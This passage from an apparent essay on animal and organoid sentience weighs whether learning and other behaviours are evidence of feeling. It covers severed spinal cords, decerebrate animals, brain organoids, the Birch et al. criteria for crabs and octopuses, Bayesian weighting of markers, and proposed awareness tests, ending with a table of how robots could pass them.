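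The rule is designed for people who disagree about where experience arises. Merker thinks the upper brainstem can produce it alone. Others locate it in the cortex but accept that the brainstem has to keep the cortex active. On either view, a cortical organoid without a brainstem lacks something experience requires, and adding a brainstem may supply all that was missing. Birch imagines researchers connecting an organoid to the whole living brainstem of a mouse. Such a system might have much the same midbrain mechanisms as a child with hydranencephaly, and Birch thinks that, to be consistent, we would then have to take its possible feelings seriously.

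An organoid that meets the rule is a candidate, but other theories might give reasons to worry about one that fails it. According to Croxford and Bayne, Niikawa and colleagues argue that, as a precaution, people should for now treat existing organoids as conscious.

### Whether experience needs a body

Croxford and Bayne reject this precaution for organoids with no sensory input or movement. They argue that a brain has a real chance of supporting consciousness only if it has developed in a body and interacted with the world. People can dream while largely cut off from their surroundings, but every known dreamer has had a body. Experience also shapes the brain's connections. People born with cataracts in both eyes never see entirely normally if the cataracts are removed after the age of ten, while people who develop cataracts as adults recover normal sight at once after surgery.

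The cataract cases show that normal vision needs visual input, but the patients were conscious all along. Every known conscious brain developed in a body, but until recently every brain did, so we would see this pattern whether or not consciousness needs a body. Croxford and Bayne do not claim to have ruled out organoid consciousness, but they conclude that organoids cut off from a body and the world are not viable candidates for it. The pattern alone is too weak to support that conclusion.

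Their second argument is that conscious states represent things, and that a state represents something only if a system uses it as a representation. Seaweed on a beach might happen to spell "dragon", but it isn't a word unless someone treats it as one. An organoid might grow something like the cortex's map of the body, but it has no body for the map to guide. They also use this argument against Birch's rule. They read Merker as saying that the brainstem produces experience only when it combines information about the body and its surroundings, and an isolated midbrain would have no such information. This is a good objection to counting any piece of midbrain tissue as a candidate. It is weaker against a brainstem that regulates an organoid's sleep and waking, because the rule requires only a realistic possibility of experience.

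A different objection is that only a whole person or animal can be conscious. In an interview with Undark (2025), the researcher Matthew Owen contrasts this with the view that consciousness consists of patterns of brain activity, which an organoid could in principle reproduce. If this objection is right, no test of an organoid's activity could show that it is conscious.

Wood and colleagues argue that organoids with several brain regions could be conscious. They point out that scientists once doubted that a human nervous system could develop outside an embryo, and organoids proved them wrong. They also argue that because heart organoids begin to beat once mature enough, brain organoids might similarly become conscious, and that sceptics should have to explain why they would not. But a heart organoid can beat without a body because beating requires only heart tissue, and the two sides dispute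 whether consciousness requires only brain tissue. Wood and colleagues are more persuasive when they warn against treating present limits, such as missing blood vessels, as permanent.

Croxford and Bayne's arguments also don't apply to organoids with sensors or computer connections. Unlike most organoids, the pole-balancing organoids at Santa Cruz received signals that depended on their own activity. This removes one reason to be confident that they feel nothing, but it isn't evidence of feeling.

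### Official positions

Scientific bodies have mostly sided with the sceptics. Wood and colleagues report that the International Society for Stem Cell Research exempts brain organoids from some ethical review because it sees no biological evidence that they are conscious or feel pain. The German National Academy of Sciences doesn't expect them to become conscious in the foreseeable future. Both are probably right about current organoids, but the lack of evidence is less reassuring when no accepted test could provide any. The best reason for their view is what organoids lack. Braingeneers' *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet* (2025) summarises the similar view of the researcher Kenneth Kosik, who thinks that current organoids fall far short of consciousness but that future ones may need careful ethical consideration.

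Birch would regulate organoids that become sentience candidates in roughly the way Britain regulates animal experiments. Researchers would need a licence and have to show that a simpler organoid could not serve the same purpose. A temporary or indefinite ban might be justified for some types of organoid. He opposes a ban on all organoid research, because organoids could replace some experiments on mice and rats, which almost everyone agrees can suffer.

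## How far the counterexamples carry the argument

People doubt that organoids feel anything mainly because of what the tissue lacks, but they doubt that a robot or a severed spinal cord does for other reasons. The argument that learning can occur without experience relies on all of these judgements, and some are much more secure than others.

| System | What it can learn | What it has not shown | Why people think it feels nothing | Main reason for doubt |
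|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severed spinal cord | To keep a leg bent; to link two stimuli | Learning an arbitrary new action | Patients feel nothing below the injury | The patient cannot report on the severed part |
| Decerebrate mammals and birds | Which tone predicts a shock; which colour brings food | Learning to escape from water (rats); relearning when the colours swap (pigeons) | The forebrain is missing | The upper brainstem may be enough for feeling |
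| People unaware of a stimulus or connection | Simple reflexes, and perhaps fear of a hidden image | Learning a new action from hidden rewards alone | They report no awareness | They may have had a faint or forgotten experience |
| Robots | To avoid an object that hit them; to walk with a leg missing | Every sign of pain in one machine | Engineers know the mechanism, and it is simple | Large artificial networks are harder to understand |
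| Cultured neurons | To hit a ball more often within a session | Robust learning from one day to the next | The network is small and flat and has no body | Nobody knows the minimum that experience requires |
| Brain organoids | To balance a pole, with software as a coach | Keeping the skill through a 45-minute rest | The tissue is immature and lacks a brainstem | Experience may not require a brainstem |

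Reports are the most direct grounds for denying experience, because they come from the person whose experience is in question. But someone who reports not seeing a picture is otherwise awake and conscious, so the report is evidence only that they didn't experience the picture. A spinal patient can report feeling nothing below the injury, but concluding that the severed part of the cord has no experience of its own requires an inference. Ruling out experience because parts of the brain are missing requires a theory of which parts experience depends on, and researchers disagree about the role of the upper brainstem.

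Small size is the weakest reason to doubt that DishBrain's cultures had subjective experience. Each mouse culture had only slightly fewer cells than a bee has neurons, and bees may well have feelings. The cultures' lack of structure is a better reason for doubt.

Knowing how a system was designed gives the most confidence that it feels nothing, at least for a simple robot arm. But the arm has so little in common with a crab that it is a poor guide to what happens inside one. A decerebrate rat is much more like the animals in dispute, which also makes it harder to be sure that the rat feels nothing. No system in the table both certainly lacks feeling and closely resembles a whole animal.

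### The charge of circularity

Anyone who uses these systems to show that learning can occur without experience has to assume that the systems have no experience. A critic can object that this begs the question, because if learning is evidence of experience, then a spinal cord's learning is some evidence that it feels. Lewes made much the same complaint about the reflex theorists.

The assumption that the cord doesn't feel would be circular if its only support were that learning doesn't require experience. But people had other reasons to doubt that the cord feels long before Grau's experiments on rats. The learning should still make them slightly less doubtful. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the cord a 2 per cent chance of feeling and thinks that learning is three times as common in systems that feel as in systems that don't. Seeing the cord learn should raise that figure to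 about 6 per cent. At 6 per cent, the cord very probably learns without feeling, so learning must be a poorer marker of experience than it seemed. Someone who started at 40 per cent would end at 67 per cent and could reasonably side with Lewes. The argument will therefore persuade only people who have good independent reasons to doubt that the cord feels.

Mason and Lavery reply in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* that nobody has to rely on one system. They think their assumption is safest for responses that appear across the whole range of S.P.U.D. subjects. Simple Pavlovian learning, for example, may occur in *Paramecium*, and researchers have reported it in severed spinal cords, decerebrate cats and sleeping people. The reason for thinking that the subject feels nothing is different in each case, so one mistake need not undermine them all. If each judgement had a one in five chance of being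 wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all four were wrong would be one in 625.

However, the mistakes may not be independent. Reber and colleagues hold that every living organism, even a single cell, is sentient. If they are right, *Paramecium* feels, and the cords, cats and sleepers all consist of cells that might feel too. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Animal sentience research*, dismiss the theory as speculative and object that its supporters' only evidence of avoidance learning in single-celled organisms is anecdotal observations from 1906. Robots, which Mason and Lavery did not use, avoid the problem. Grey Walter's circuit linked a whistle to a knock but contained no cells, so the belief that all life feels gives no reason to think the circuit felt anything.

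Fewer systems provide evidence that harder kinds of learning can occur without experience. Mason and Lavery say that plants do not learn from the consequences of their actions, and the evidence that people can do so from images they do not consciously see is mixed. The claim that this kind of learning, called instrumental learning, can occur without experience therefore depends mainly on evidence from severed spinal cords, decerebrate animals and machines.

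Even someone who rejects every judgement in the table has to treat like cases alike. If learning to hold up a leg is good evidence that a crab feels pain, it should also be some evidence that a severed cord does. Anyone who accepts this evidence for the crab but not for the cord needs to point to another difference between them, such as the crab's brain. Much of the case for pain in the crab then depends on its brain rather than its learning. This part of the argument isn't circular, because it doesn't assume that any of the systems feels nothing.

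### The same response with and without feeling

A crab might feel something when it makes a response that a spinal cord can make without feeling. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, give the example of someone who touches a hot stove. The hand starts to withdraw before the pain begins, so the pain can't have triggered the withdrawal. The person still feels pain, and an animal that withdraws by reflex may too.

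Crump and colleagues warn that although some forms of associative learning can happen unconsciously in people, it doesn't follow that no form can raise the probability of sentience in any animal. The experiments on people also show only what a conscious creature can do during a lapse in awareness. Mason and Lavery describe monkeys with damage to the visual cortex that learned to look in a particular direction when rewarded with a visual cue in the blind part of their visual field. Researchers had previously paired the cue with juice. The monkeys could presumably still taste and want juice, and a creature that had never experienced anything might not be able to learn this way.

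The biologist Marian Dawkins suggests that many animals could be like people in "unconscious mode". Crump and colleagues answer that such animals should then lack abilities that people have never shown unconsciously, such as weighing a risk of injury against a reward, tending wounds flexibly and valuing painkillers in sophisticated ways.

This answer depends on how thoroughly researchers have looked for those abilities in unaware people. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, say it is unclear whether anyone has investigated if consciousness helps people weigh risks against rewards. Crump and colleagues also cite Skora's experiments on instrumental learning, but other researchers have found conflicting results.

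The philosopher Patrick Butlin raises the possibility that an ability linked to consciousness in people has no such link in other animals. Crump and colleagues agree that this could be true of any single ability, since an animal without consciousness could have evolved another way to do the same thing. They think it is less likely when an animal has many such abilities. How strongly a response indicates feeling therefore depends on how often it occurs with feeling and how often without.

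### Putting numbers on a marker

Bayes' rule turns these two frequencies into a probability. If someone observes a response, the probability that the system is sentient becomes:

probability = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here *p* is the probability before the observation, *a* is the share of sentient systems that show the response, and *b* is the share of non-sentient systems that show it. The figures below are illustrative because nobody has measured *a* or *b* for a real marker. Both examples start from *p* = 0.30.

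| Marker | *a* | *b* | Probability if the system shows it | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common response | 95% | 90% | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Selective response | 60% | 10% | 0.72 | 0.16 |

If the initial probability that a system is sentient is 0.30, and 95 per cent of sentient systems and 90 per cent of non-sentient ones show the common response, then observing it raises the probability only to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.63), or about 0.31. Observing its absence would change the probability more. The selective response is much stronger evidence of sentience when it occurs, although 40 per cent of sentient systems lack it.

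Each counterexample is a reason to raise *b*, but how far depends on which non-sentient systems we compare against. The useful comparison is with an animal that has to find food and avoid injury, as a crab does, but feels nothing. Natural selection would favour pulling away from harm in such an animal, and probably also learning what predicts harm, so *b* should be high for both behaviours. Including rocks and rivers, which nobody needs help telling from crabs, would bring *b* close to zero and make learning look like an excellent marker, because they neither feel nor learn.

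No one has ever identified with certainty an animal that lacks feeling, so severed spinal cords and robots serve as substitutes. They show that simple mechanisms can produce some of the responses taken as evidence of feeling, which makes it likely that an animal without feeling would have those responses too. They provide much less evidence about abilities that no cord or robot has shown.

### Whether weak markers add up

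The common response has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 to 0.90, or about 1.06. Eight independent markers with this ratio multiply to about 1.54, which raises a probability of 0.30 to only 0.40. It would take about 33 such markers to provide as much evidence as one selective response.

Multiplying the ratios gives the right answer only if the markers are independent. Suppose three markers each have a ratio of 3. If they are independent, they raise a probability of 0.30 to 0.92. If a single mechanism produces all three, so that any system with one has the others, they count as one marker and raise it only to 0.56.

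### Eight criteria for crabs and octopuses

The UK government used such a list when it decided which invertebrates to recognise in law. It commissioned the 2021 report by Birch and colleagues, who reviewed more than 300 studies of cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and decapods, such as crabs and lobsters. They asked whether an animal:

1. has nociceptors;
2. has brain regions that combine information from different senses;
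3. has nerve pathways that connect the nociceptors to those regions;
4. responds to harm differently under the influence of painkillers, similar drugs or its own neurotransmitters;
5. weighs a threat against a possible reward;
6. protects or tends an injury in a flexible way;
7. learns to associate harm with a neutral stimulus, or learns new ways to avoid harm;
8. values painkillers when injured, for example by learning to give them to itself.

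High confidence that an animal meets three or four criteria counts as "substantial" evidence of sentience, five or six as "strong" and seven or eight as "very strong". Octopuses met seven, and there was medium confidence that they met the eighth, weighing threats against rewards. True crabs met five. They did not meet the criteria for nerve pathways, weighing threats against rewards and valuing painkillers because there was little evidence, not because they had failed a test.

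Birch and colleagues recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods, including nautiluses and the penaeid shrimps common in farming, though these two each met only one criterion with high confidence. They argued that the law already protects every mammal on evidence from a few species, much of it from laboratory rats. According to the London School of Economics, where the group did the review, the findings persuaded the government to extend its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to cephalopods and decapods. In his 2024 book, Birch is more cautious about the suborder that includes penaeid shrimps. He calls these animals "investigation priorities", which need more research before they can count as sentience candidates.

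### How the S.P.U.D. subjects score

Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, defend using five criteria as the threshold for protection, but they acknowledge that S.P.U.D. subjects meet many of the criteria. Unconscious people, for example, meet the first four. This is a weak objection because those criteria concern whether an animal is equipped to feel pain, as an unconscious person is.

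Decerebrate rats are a more serious problem. They have nociceptors, pull their tails away less under morphine, and turn to lick an injury. Decerebrate mammals can also learn what predicts a shock, and their remaining brainstem arguably combines information from several senses. On that generous count, a decerebrate rat meets the same five criteria as a true crab. Either such rats have a serious claim to sentience, or an animal can meet five criteria without being sentient.

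The case for the crab may still be stronger, because animals can meet the same criterion in very different ways. Crump and colleagues, who include the 2021 report's five authors, say there is strong evidence of operant conditioning in decapods, a harder kind of learning than linking a tone to a shock. Their critics have also persuaded them to propose a stricter learning criterion, which would exclude simple Pavlovian learning in which the two stimuli overlap and give more weight to trace conditioning, reversal learning and instrumental learning. This would remove one of the clearest matches with the S.P.U.D. subjects, though decerebrate animals have also shown some of the harder kinds of learning.

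The report says that none of the criteria is a "smoking gun" and calls the grading scheme a rule of thumb. Fischer and colleagues add that "strong evidence" means evidence strong enough to justify precautions, and that it doesn't have to make sentience more likely than not. That is a reasonable standard for a law, but most people would take "strong evidence of sentience" to mean that the animal probably feels.

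### Counting and weighing the criteria

Critics also object that some criteria overlap. An injured animal that learns to give itself a painkiller meets the criterion on valuing painkillers, but it has also learned something and responded to a drug. Crump and colleagues admit the criteria are not fully independent. They still prefer a long, varied list to one or two indicators, partly because researchers have barely studied many of these animals and, with a short list, might have no evidence to assess.

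Other critics want to give the criteria numerical weights. Crump and colleagues reject this because experts disagree about which criteria matter most and any precise figure would be arbitrary. But a threshold of five out of eight already gives every criterion the same weight, including nociceptors, which the group considers weak evidence. Fischer and colleagues suggest up to two points for valuing painkillers and up to one for associative learning. Weak evidence would earn a quarter of the available points and robust evidence all of them. The exact numbers would still be somewhat arbitrary, but anyone could change them and see whether the recommendation changed.

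The scheme also treats a failed test like one nobody has run, since neither adds to the count. Fischer and colleagues would let evidence that an animal lacks a trait count against it. In the illustrative figures above, failing to show even the common response reduced the probability from 0.30 to 0.18.

This change would make little difference at present. Crump and colleagues report that their reviews of cephalopods, decapods and insects never found evidence suggesting that an animal failed a criterion. We would expect this if the animals are sentient, but also if researchers rarely publish negative results. In the second case, published successes are weaker evidence than they look, because animals without feeling would accumulate them too. The criteria do distinguish between some animals, however. According to the 2021 report, jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any of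 them. This could be because the criteria track sentience, or only because they track how complex a nervous system is.

### Whether the evidence justifies a law

Diggles and colleagues argue in *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes and Aquatic Invertebrates* (2024) that welfare laws should rely on validated, measurable indicators, and that legislating without strong evidence of sentience may have harmful unintended consequences. They are right that validated indicators are lacking. Brown and Birch concede that nobody knows how closely the ability to weigh harms against rewards correlates with other proposed markers across species, or whether people can weigh them just as well unconsciously.

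Researchers can't validate a marker of sentience as they would a medical test, by checking its results against known cases, because there are no known cases outside humans. A government that waited for full validation might never protect any invertebrate. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) therefore proposes that governments ask whether an animal is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. This would let them act before the science is settled, but it wouldn't strengthen the evidence.

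Fischer and colleagues defend the threshold by citing the United States' decision in 1970 to extend its Animal Welfare Act to birds. They estimate that birds would then have met only three of the eight criteria with high confidence, whereas cockroaches and flies now meet six. They argue that if it was right to protect birds on so little evidence, a threshold of five is demanding enough. They anticipate the objection that birds already seemed likely to feel, and reply that this was less obvious then, when behaviourism was influential and many people thought consciousness required a neocortex.

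People may approve of the 1970 decision largely because they now believe that birds feel, which its makers could not have known from those three criteria. The law also excluded birds used in research and farming, so it is a precedent for a precaution that imposes a fairly small burden. How much evidence a law needs depends on the burden it imposes and how much suffering it might prevent, and the number of criteria an animal meets measures neither. Someone can therefore reject the list as evidence and still favour protection. Mason and Lavery, for example, are not convinced there is strong evidence that fish feel, but they treat the fish in their own work as sentient.

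## Behavioural tests that would be better evidence

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, Mason and Lavery also suggest what would persuade them that fish feel. They look for tasks that people can do only when aware of the stimulus or feeling involved, and that severed spinal cords, decerebrate animals and the other S.P.U.D. subjects fail. They name four promising areas: memory over short delays, strict operant learning, reports of inner states, and higher abilities such as recognising oneself in a mirror. They don't claim anyone has yet shown that a task in these areas requires awareness.

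A S.P.U.D. subject may fail a task for reasons unrelated to feeling. For example, a trainer has nothing to reward if a severed cord never moves without a prompt. Comparing people who are aware of a stimulus with people who are not is more informative, because the brain and the task can stay much the same.

### Acting after a delay

*"Real-time" obstacle avoidance in the absence of primary visual cortex* (Striemer, Chapman and Goodale, 2009) describes a man who was blind on his left side after damage to the visual cortex. Blindsight could guide his reach around obstacles, but not from memory, and a two-second wait before reaching was enough to abolish the ability. *Preserved Grip Scaling to Unseen Objects Following a Unilateral Lesion to V1* (Whitwell, 2010) describes a woman with similar damage who opened her hand to suit the width of an unseen object, but only if she grasped it immediately.

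If unconscious vision can guide a movement only while the object is there, an animal that acts correctly after a delay must be using something more. That could be conscious vision, or it could be a stored record of how the object looked. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes another patient, D.F., who is not blind but has great difficulty seeing shapes. Her grip fits an object in front of her but loses all relation to its size after a two-second delay, while healthy people's grip still fits after 30 seconds. The review attributes this to two pathways in the brain, one that guides immediate grasping and another that stores how the object looked. The patients may therefore fail after a delay because their injuries keep information out of the store, and an animal might have such a store without experiencing anything.

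Some unconscious information also seems to survive a delay. In *Action Without Awareness*, people reached for targets whose size a mask had hidden. They could only guess the size, yet moved more slowly towards smaller targets, even after a delay. In 2011 David Soto and colleagues reported that people could remember the tilt of a pattern they said they hadn't seen. Yoshida, Hafed and Isa (2017), in *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys*, list short-term memory for places among the abilities that remain after damage to the visual cortex. So although a two-second delay is a useful addition to a test, responding correctly after it is weak evidence of experience by itself.

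### New actions and chains of learning

Strict operant learning is more relevant to pain, because a reward or punishment is part of the task. Mason and Lavery propose giving people a lever, a button and a switch with hardly any instructions. One would deliver a reward too faint to notice, such as a tiny dose of a pleasant drug. Another would deliver an unnoticeable punishment, such as a masked angry face, and the third would do nothing. If people came to prefer the one that delivered the reward, they would have learned a new action without feeling the reward. If they didn't, feeling the reward might be necessary for this learning, or the hidden rewards might have been too weak.

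Existing experiments stop short of this because the participants had instructions, as they did in the experiments with hidden symbols and faint doses of morphine. In one, people squeezed a handle harder when a hidden picture showed a larger sum of money. In another, the effect of hidden food pictures on how hard people worked depended on what they had just eaten. That is close to the usual test of goal-directed action, which is whether an animal works less for a food after eating its fill of it.

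The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose a stricter test, under which operant learning involves sentience if it includes second-order conditioning. In this kind of conditioning, a signal for a reward becomes rewarding in itself. For example, a rat that has learned that a click means food may then learn to press a lever just to hear the click. This lets an animal build up long chains of actions. Mason and Lavery point out that researchers could try this on a severed spinal cord by repeatedly pairing a light touch with a shock, then seeing whether the leg learns to avoid the touch alone. If it did, the case for the proposal would be much weaker.

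The monkeys that learned where to look from a cue in their blind field come close to a counterexample, since they had learned the value of the cue itself. *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys* reports that they kept searching for a hidden target after the cue appeared in their blind field, but stopped when it appeared in the intact part of their visual field. This suggests they were less sure of having found the target when the cue was in the blind field. According to *Implicit Selective Attention*, a review, the cue was already conditioned when it appeared in the blind field. The monkeys may therefore have learned its value while they could see it, and that first step may still require awareness.

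Second-order conditioning is also part of a larger set of abilities that Ginsburg and Jablonka call "unlimited associative learning". An animal with the full set can:

- learn about new combinations of features, such as a certain colour with a certain shape, and new combinations of actions;
- link events that are separated in time;
- use what it has learned as the basis for further learning;
- quickly change the value it gives to something when circumstances change.

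Such an animal could learn far more associations than it would meet in its lifetime. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that this requires the same ingredients as consciousness, including binding separate features into one object and sharing information across the brain. They treat the full set as a sign that an animal is conscious, but don't conclude that an animal without it feels nothing.

S.P.U.D. subjects have shown some of these abilities separately. Decerebrate guinea pigs have linked events across a gap, and decerebrate cats have relearned which tone predicts a shock. The case for consciousness therefore depends on finding the whole set in one animal, and on a theory of why the set requires experience. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, counts Ginsburg and Jablonka's theory among those that merge consciousness with cognition. Ginsburg and Jablonka give reasons for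 connecting the two, but an animal could perhaps bind features and share information without feeling anything.

### Reporting an inner state

Drug researchers can train rats to signal how a drug affects them. A rat learns to press one lever when it has had the drug and another when it hasn't, and gets food for the correct choice. Mason and Lavery describe rats that learned to signal an alcohol hangover this way. The rats also pressed the hangover lever during morphine withdrawal and after an eight-hour shift in their daily schedule, which is like jet lag. Other rats learned to signal PTZ, a drug that causes anxiety. They also pressed the PTZ lever when they met a cat, and anti-anxiety drugs stopped them from detecting PTZ.

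The rats were evidently responding to something these situations have in common, rather than to one chemical. This is more relevant to sentience than most of the evidence from vision, because anxiety and hangovers feel bad to people. But decerebrate pigeons also learned to use a coloured light to decide when to peck, and a rat might use an anxious brain state in the same way without feeling anxious.

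Mason and Lavery suggest requiring more than 90 per cent correct answers, since unaware people and decerebrate birds reach 60 or 70 per cent at best. They also suggest penalising mistakes and letting the animal decline to answer. The higher pass mark would exclude the unconscious performances known so far, but a strong signal might also produce a score that high without being felt.

The option to decline is modelled on human behaviour. People who guess correctly about something they didn't consciously see are often unwilling to bet on their guess. Robert Hampton, a psychologist at Emory University, gave monkeys this option in a memory test. Griffin reports in *Animals know more than we used to think* that the monkeys learned to avoid the test when they didn't remember the images. Hampton (2019) finds solid grounds for thinking that some primates can monitor what they know. But monitoring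 a memory is not the same as experiencing it, and Hampton remains agnostic about animal consciousness.

Monkeys with damage to the visual cortex can also locate a stimulus when they have to choose a place, but fail to report it when "nothing there" is a possible answer. This closely resembles human blindsight. But it won't convince a sceptic, Crump and Birch (2022) explain in *Animal Consciousness*, because a sceptic can regard the "nothing there" response as one more trained action under unconscious control. If monkeys do see consciously, the experiment would be good evidence about which part of the brain they use to do so.

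Andreas Nieder and colleagues had two carrion crows report whether a grey square had flashed on a screen, as it did in half the trials. After 2.5 seconds a coloured square appeared. When it was red, the crow had to move its head if there had been a grey square and keep still if there hadn't. When it was blue, the rule was reversed. Until the coloured square appeared, the crow had to remember whether it had detected the grey square and could not prepare its response.

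The researchers then made the grey square so faint that the crows detected it only about half the time. During the delay, some neurons fired differently depending on the answer the crow would later give, even when the squares were equally faint. Nieder's group concluded that these neurons reflect conscious perception. Gutfreund objects that any animal deciding whether something is there must have brain activity that differs with its decision. Crump and Birch add that the crows needed 26,000 and 41,000 training trials, whereas people can report what they see in new ways without practice.

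The objections are good reasons to doubt that the head movements are reports, but the task could be improved. Crump and Birch suggest using rules that require an animal to combine several features, or having it answer through another sense. They cite bumblebees that learned by sight which of two shapes, a ball or a cube, brought a reward, and then spent more time on that shape in the dark, where they could only touch it. Mason and Lavery find it extremely plausible that the crows' task detects conscious perception. They propose giving people the same task and asking them what they saw, which would at least show whether people can do it unconsciously.

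### Monkeys that responded in opposite ways

A hidden stimulus usually has the same effect as a visible one, but weaker. Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys*, looked for a task in which a hidden stimulus has the opposite effect. They ran seven experiments, with four monkeys and 145 people by Crump and Birch's count.

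A star appeared on one side of a screen, and then a target appeared on the other. Subjects who learned this rule could find the target sooner by looking away from the star. The star stayed on the screen either for 250 milliseconds (Gutfreund gives 400) or for only 17 or 33, too short for people to report seeing it. For comparison, the researchers also showed stars that gave no clue to the target's position.

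With the long-lasting star, both people and monkeys found the target faster than in the comparison trials. With the brief star they were slower, because it drew their attention to the wrong side and they didn't learn to look away. The researchers concluded that monkeys, like people, have both conscious and unconscious vision.

Hampton, in *Animal consciousness*, calls the experiments clever but disputes that they show a true double dissociation, a pattern researchers often take as evidence of two separate systems. *Measuring unconscious cognition* explains that if one measure rises while another falls, they can't both simply be rising with the strength of a single signal. But Ben-Haim's group varied only how long the star lasted and used only one task.

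A single signal could produce their result if it had two effects. Suppose that every star attracts the eyes, which slows the response by 20 milliseconds. Any star that lasts longer than 100 milliseconds also lets the subject apply the rule, which speeds the response up by 60. Overall, a brief star then slows the response by 20 milliseconds, and a long one speeds it up by 40. The effect reverses, although nothing in the example requires experience.

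To try to separate awareness from signal strength, the researchers told some people about the brief stars partway through the experiment. Many of them then reported seeing the brief stars and did nearly as well as with the long ones, although the signal was no stronger. Monkeys can't be tested this way because they can't be told about the stars. Crump and Birch accept the comparison between people and monkeys because human and monkey brains are so alike, but point out that this argument wouldn't apply to crabs. Even rats don't reliably respond to masked stimuli as people do.

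Gutfreund calls the whole argument circular because it assumes that an animal that responds like a person also feels like one. That criticism is too strong, because the experiments on people show that the reversal accompanies awareness in humans, which is some reason to expect the same in monkeys, their close relatives. Ben-Haim and a colleague, Steve Chang, themselves told the Yale Daily News, in *Yale study explores visual consciousness in rhesus monkeys*, that it is hard to "prove" experience in animals that can't speak.

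People may also be partly aware of such brief cues, since participants in *To look or not to look* located cues lasting 16 milliseconds better than chance. Researchers also disagree about what unnoticed cues do. *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access* reports that people detect a target faster if it appears to the same eye as an earlier cue, although they can't tell which eye that was. It suggests that the cue attracts attention unconsciously. Gayet (2026), in *No need to invoke 'unconscious attention' to explain the perceptual advantage*, replies that the cue may just make that eye temporarily dominant.

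Hampton mainly objects that nobody has explained why looking away from a star should require consciousness when people can learn grammar and complex movements unconsciously. Hampton and Jackson make the same point about the whole field in *Endorsing Nonhuman Consciousness Is Defensible Ethics but Dubious Science*. They accept treating animals as conscious for ethical reasons, but argue that science first needs to specify which effects of consciousness can't occur without it.

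### The facilitation hypothesis

*The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2020) proposes the modest "facilitation hypothesis" that consciously perceiving a stimulus makes it easier to exercise a group of abilities involving that stimulus, compared with perceiving it unconsciously. People with very different theories of consciousness can accept this because it doesn't specify how experience helps, but it excludes the view that experience has no effect on cognition.

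Birch's candidate abilities include rapid reversal learning and trace conditioning in which the animal also learns how long the gap lasts. In a reversal experiment by Travers, Frith and Shea, arrowheads predicted where a target would appear, and then the relationship reversed. People adapted within 100 trials if they saw the arrowheads, but not if the arrowheads were masked. Birch's claim is about speed, so the decerebrate cats that managed a reversal don't contradict it if they needed much more practice.

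The third candidate is learning that connects different senses. Watching a speaker's lips can change which speech sound people hear, but the effect disappeared when researchers kept people from consciously seeing the lips. Others have since reported that people can link sounds and images when they are aware of neither. Birch suspects that some participants heard a sound without recognising it as a word, and considers it an open question whether linking the senses requires awareness.

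Finding all three abilities in bees wouldn't be enough for Birch, because a critic could say that bees do unconsciously what people do consciously. Researchers would also have to show that the abilities depend on a common condition:

1. They find a way to hide a stimulus that stops bees from using it in one of the tasks, for example by flashing another image immediately afterwards.
2. They check whether the same treatment also stops the bees from using it in the other tasks.
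3. They check that simpler learning about the hidden stimulus continues.
4. They repeat the tests in other species, to see whether animals that have one of the abilities usually have the rest.

Crump and Birch suggest varying how long the stimulus lasts. If bees suddenly improve at one task when the stimulus lasts 50 milliseconds, researchers can check whether they improve at other tasks at the same duration. A stronger signal should make every task easier, but there is no obvious reason why very different tasks should all become possible at the same duration. The more tasks share this threshold, the harder it is to explain the pattern by signal strength alone.

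Bees show parts of the pattern. Honeybees can link an odour with sugar that arrives about five seconds later, although nobody has shown that they learn the length of the gap. Bumblebees can tell roughly when a second reward is due after 6, 12 or 36 seconds, and they learn reversals in fewer than 100 trials. After finding food at a cross-shaped pattern of scent, they also prefer a visible cross. When Birch wrote in 2020, nobody had tested whether masking affects any of these abilities in bees.

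A shared threshold would be much better evidence than a list of separate abilities, because it would show that bees process some stimuli in a distinct way that helps with the same tasks as conscious perception does in people. It wouldn't establish that bees consciously perceive those stimuli, because all three abilities might depend on a short-term memory that only longer-lasting stimuli can enter. The method is also of little use for snails or earthworms, which may have too few of the abilities to test, whether or not they feel anything.

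### Testing for pain rather than sight

A bee that passed all of Birch's tests might see consciously and still be unable to suffer. The cleaner wrasse, a small fish that recognises itself in a mirror, might also be conscious but unable to suffer, so Mason and Lavery propose a version of the mirror test that involves harm.

In this "mirror test with biting parasite", researchers repeatedly put two marks on the head of a fish that is used to mirrors. The fish can see these marks only in its reflection. One mark, say a black triangle, hurts or irritates, and the other, a white circle, doesn't. The researchers then put a harmless copy of each mark on the fish's tail, where it can see them directly. If the fish reacts more to the triangle on its tail than to the circle, and doesn't react that way to a triangle on the side of the tank, it has connected the reflection, its own body and the earlier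 irritation.

This result would be impressive, but weaker evidence of pain than it seems. The fish needs to recognise its body, which the ordinary mirror test already shows. It also needs to learn that the triangle predicts something harmful, a kind of Pavlovian learning that decerebrate cats and severed spinal cords can manage. A fish that could see consciously but had nociception without felt pain might do both.

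Mason and Lavery's proposed memory test seems more promising. In an existing experiment, rats encountered four odours in different places and later earned a reward by choosing whichever of two had come earlier. In the new version, rats would encounter odours in different states, such as hungry or full, and later have to choose the one they had met in the worse state. To succeed, a rat would need to remember a state it was no longer in and use that memory to answer a new kind of question. A reflex or an immediate response to a drug could not do this. But the rat might remember only that its stomach had been empty, so researchers would also need to test whether people can do the task with states they never felt.

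### Tests a robot could pass

An engineer who knew these tests in advance could build a robot to pass any of them, in most cases with fairly simple parts.

| Test | What the robot would need |
|---|---|
| Reaching after a delay | A memory for where the object was |
| Operant learning and second-order conditioning | A standard reinforcement learning program, which can pass value back from a reward to earlier actions and signals |
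| Signalling an inner state | A sensor for its own condition, such as its battery level |
| Declining a test | An estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, with a cut-off |
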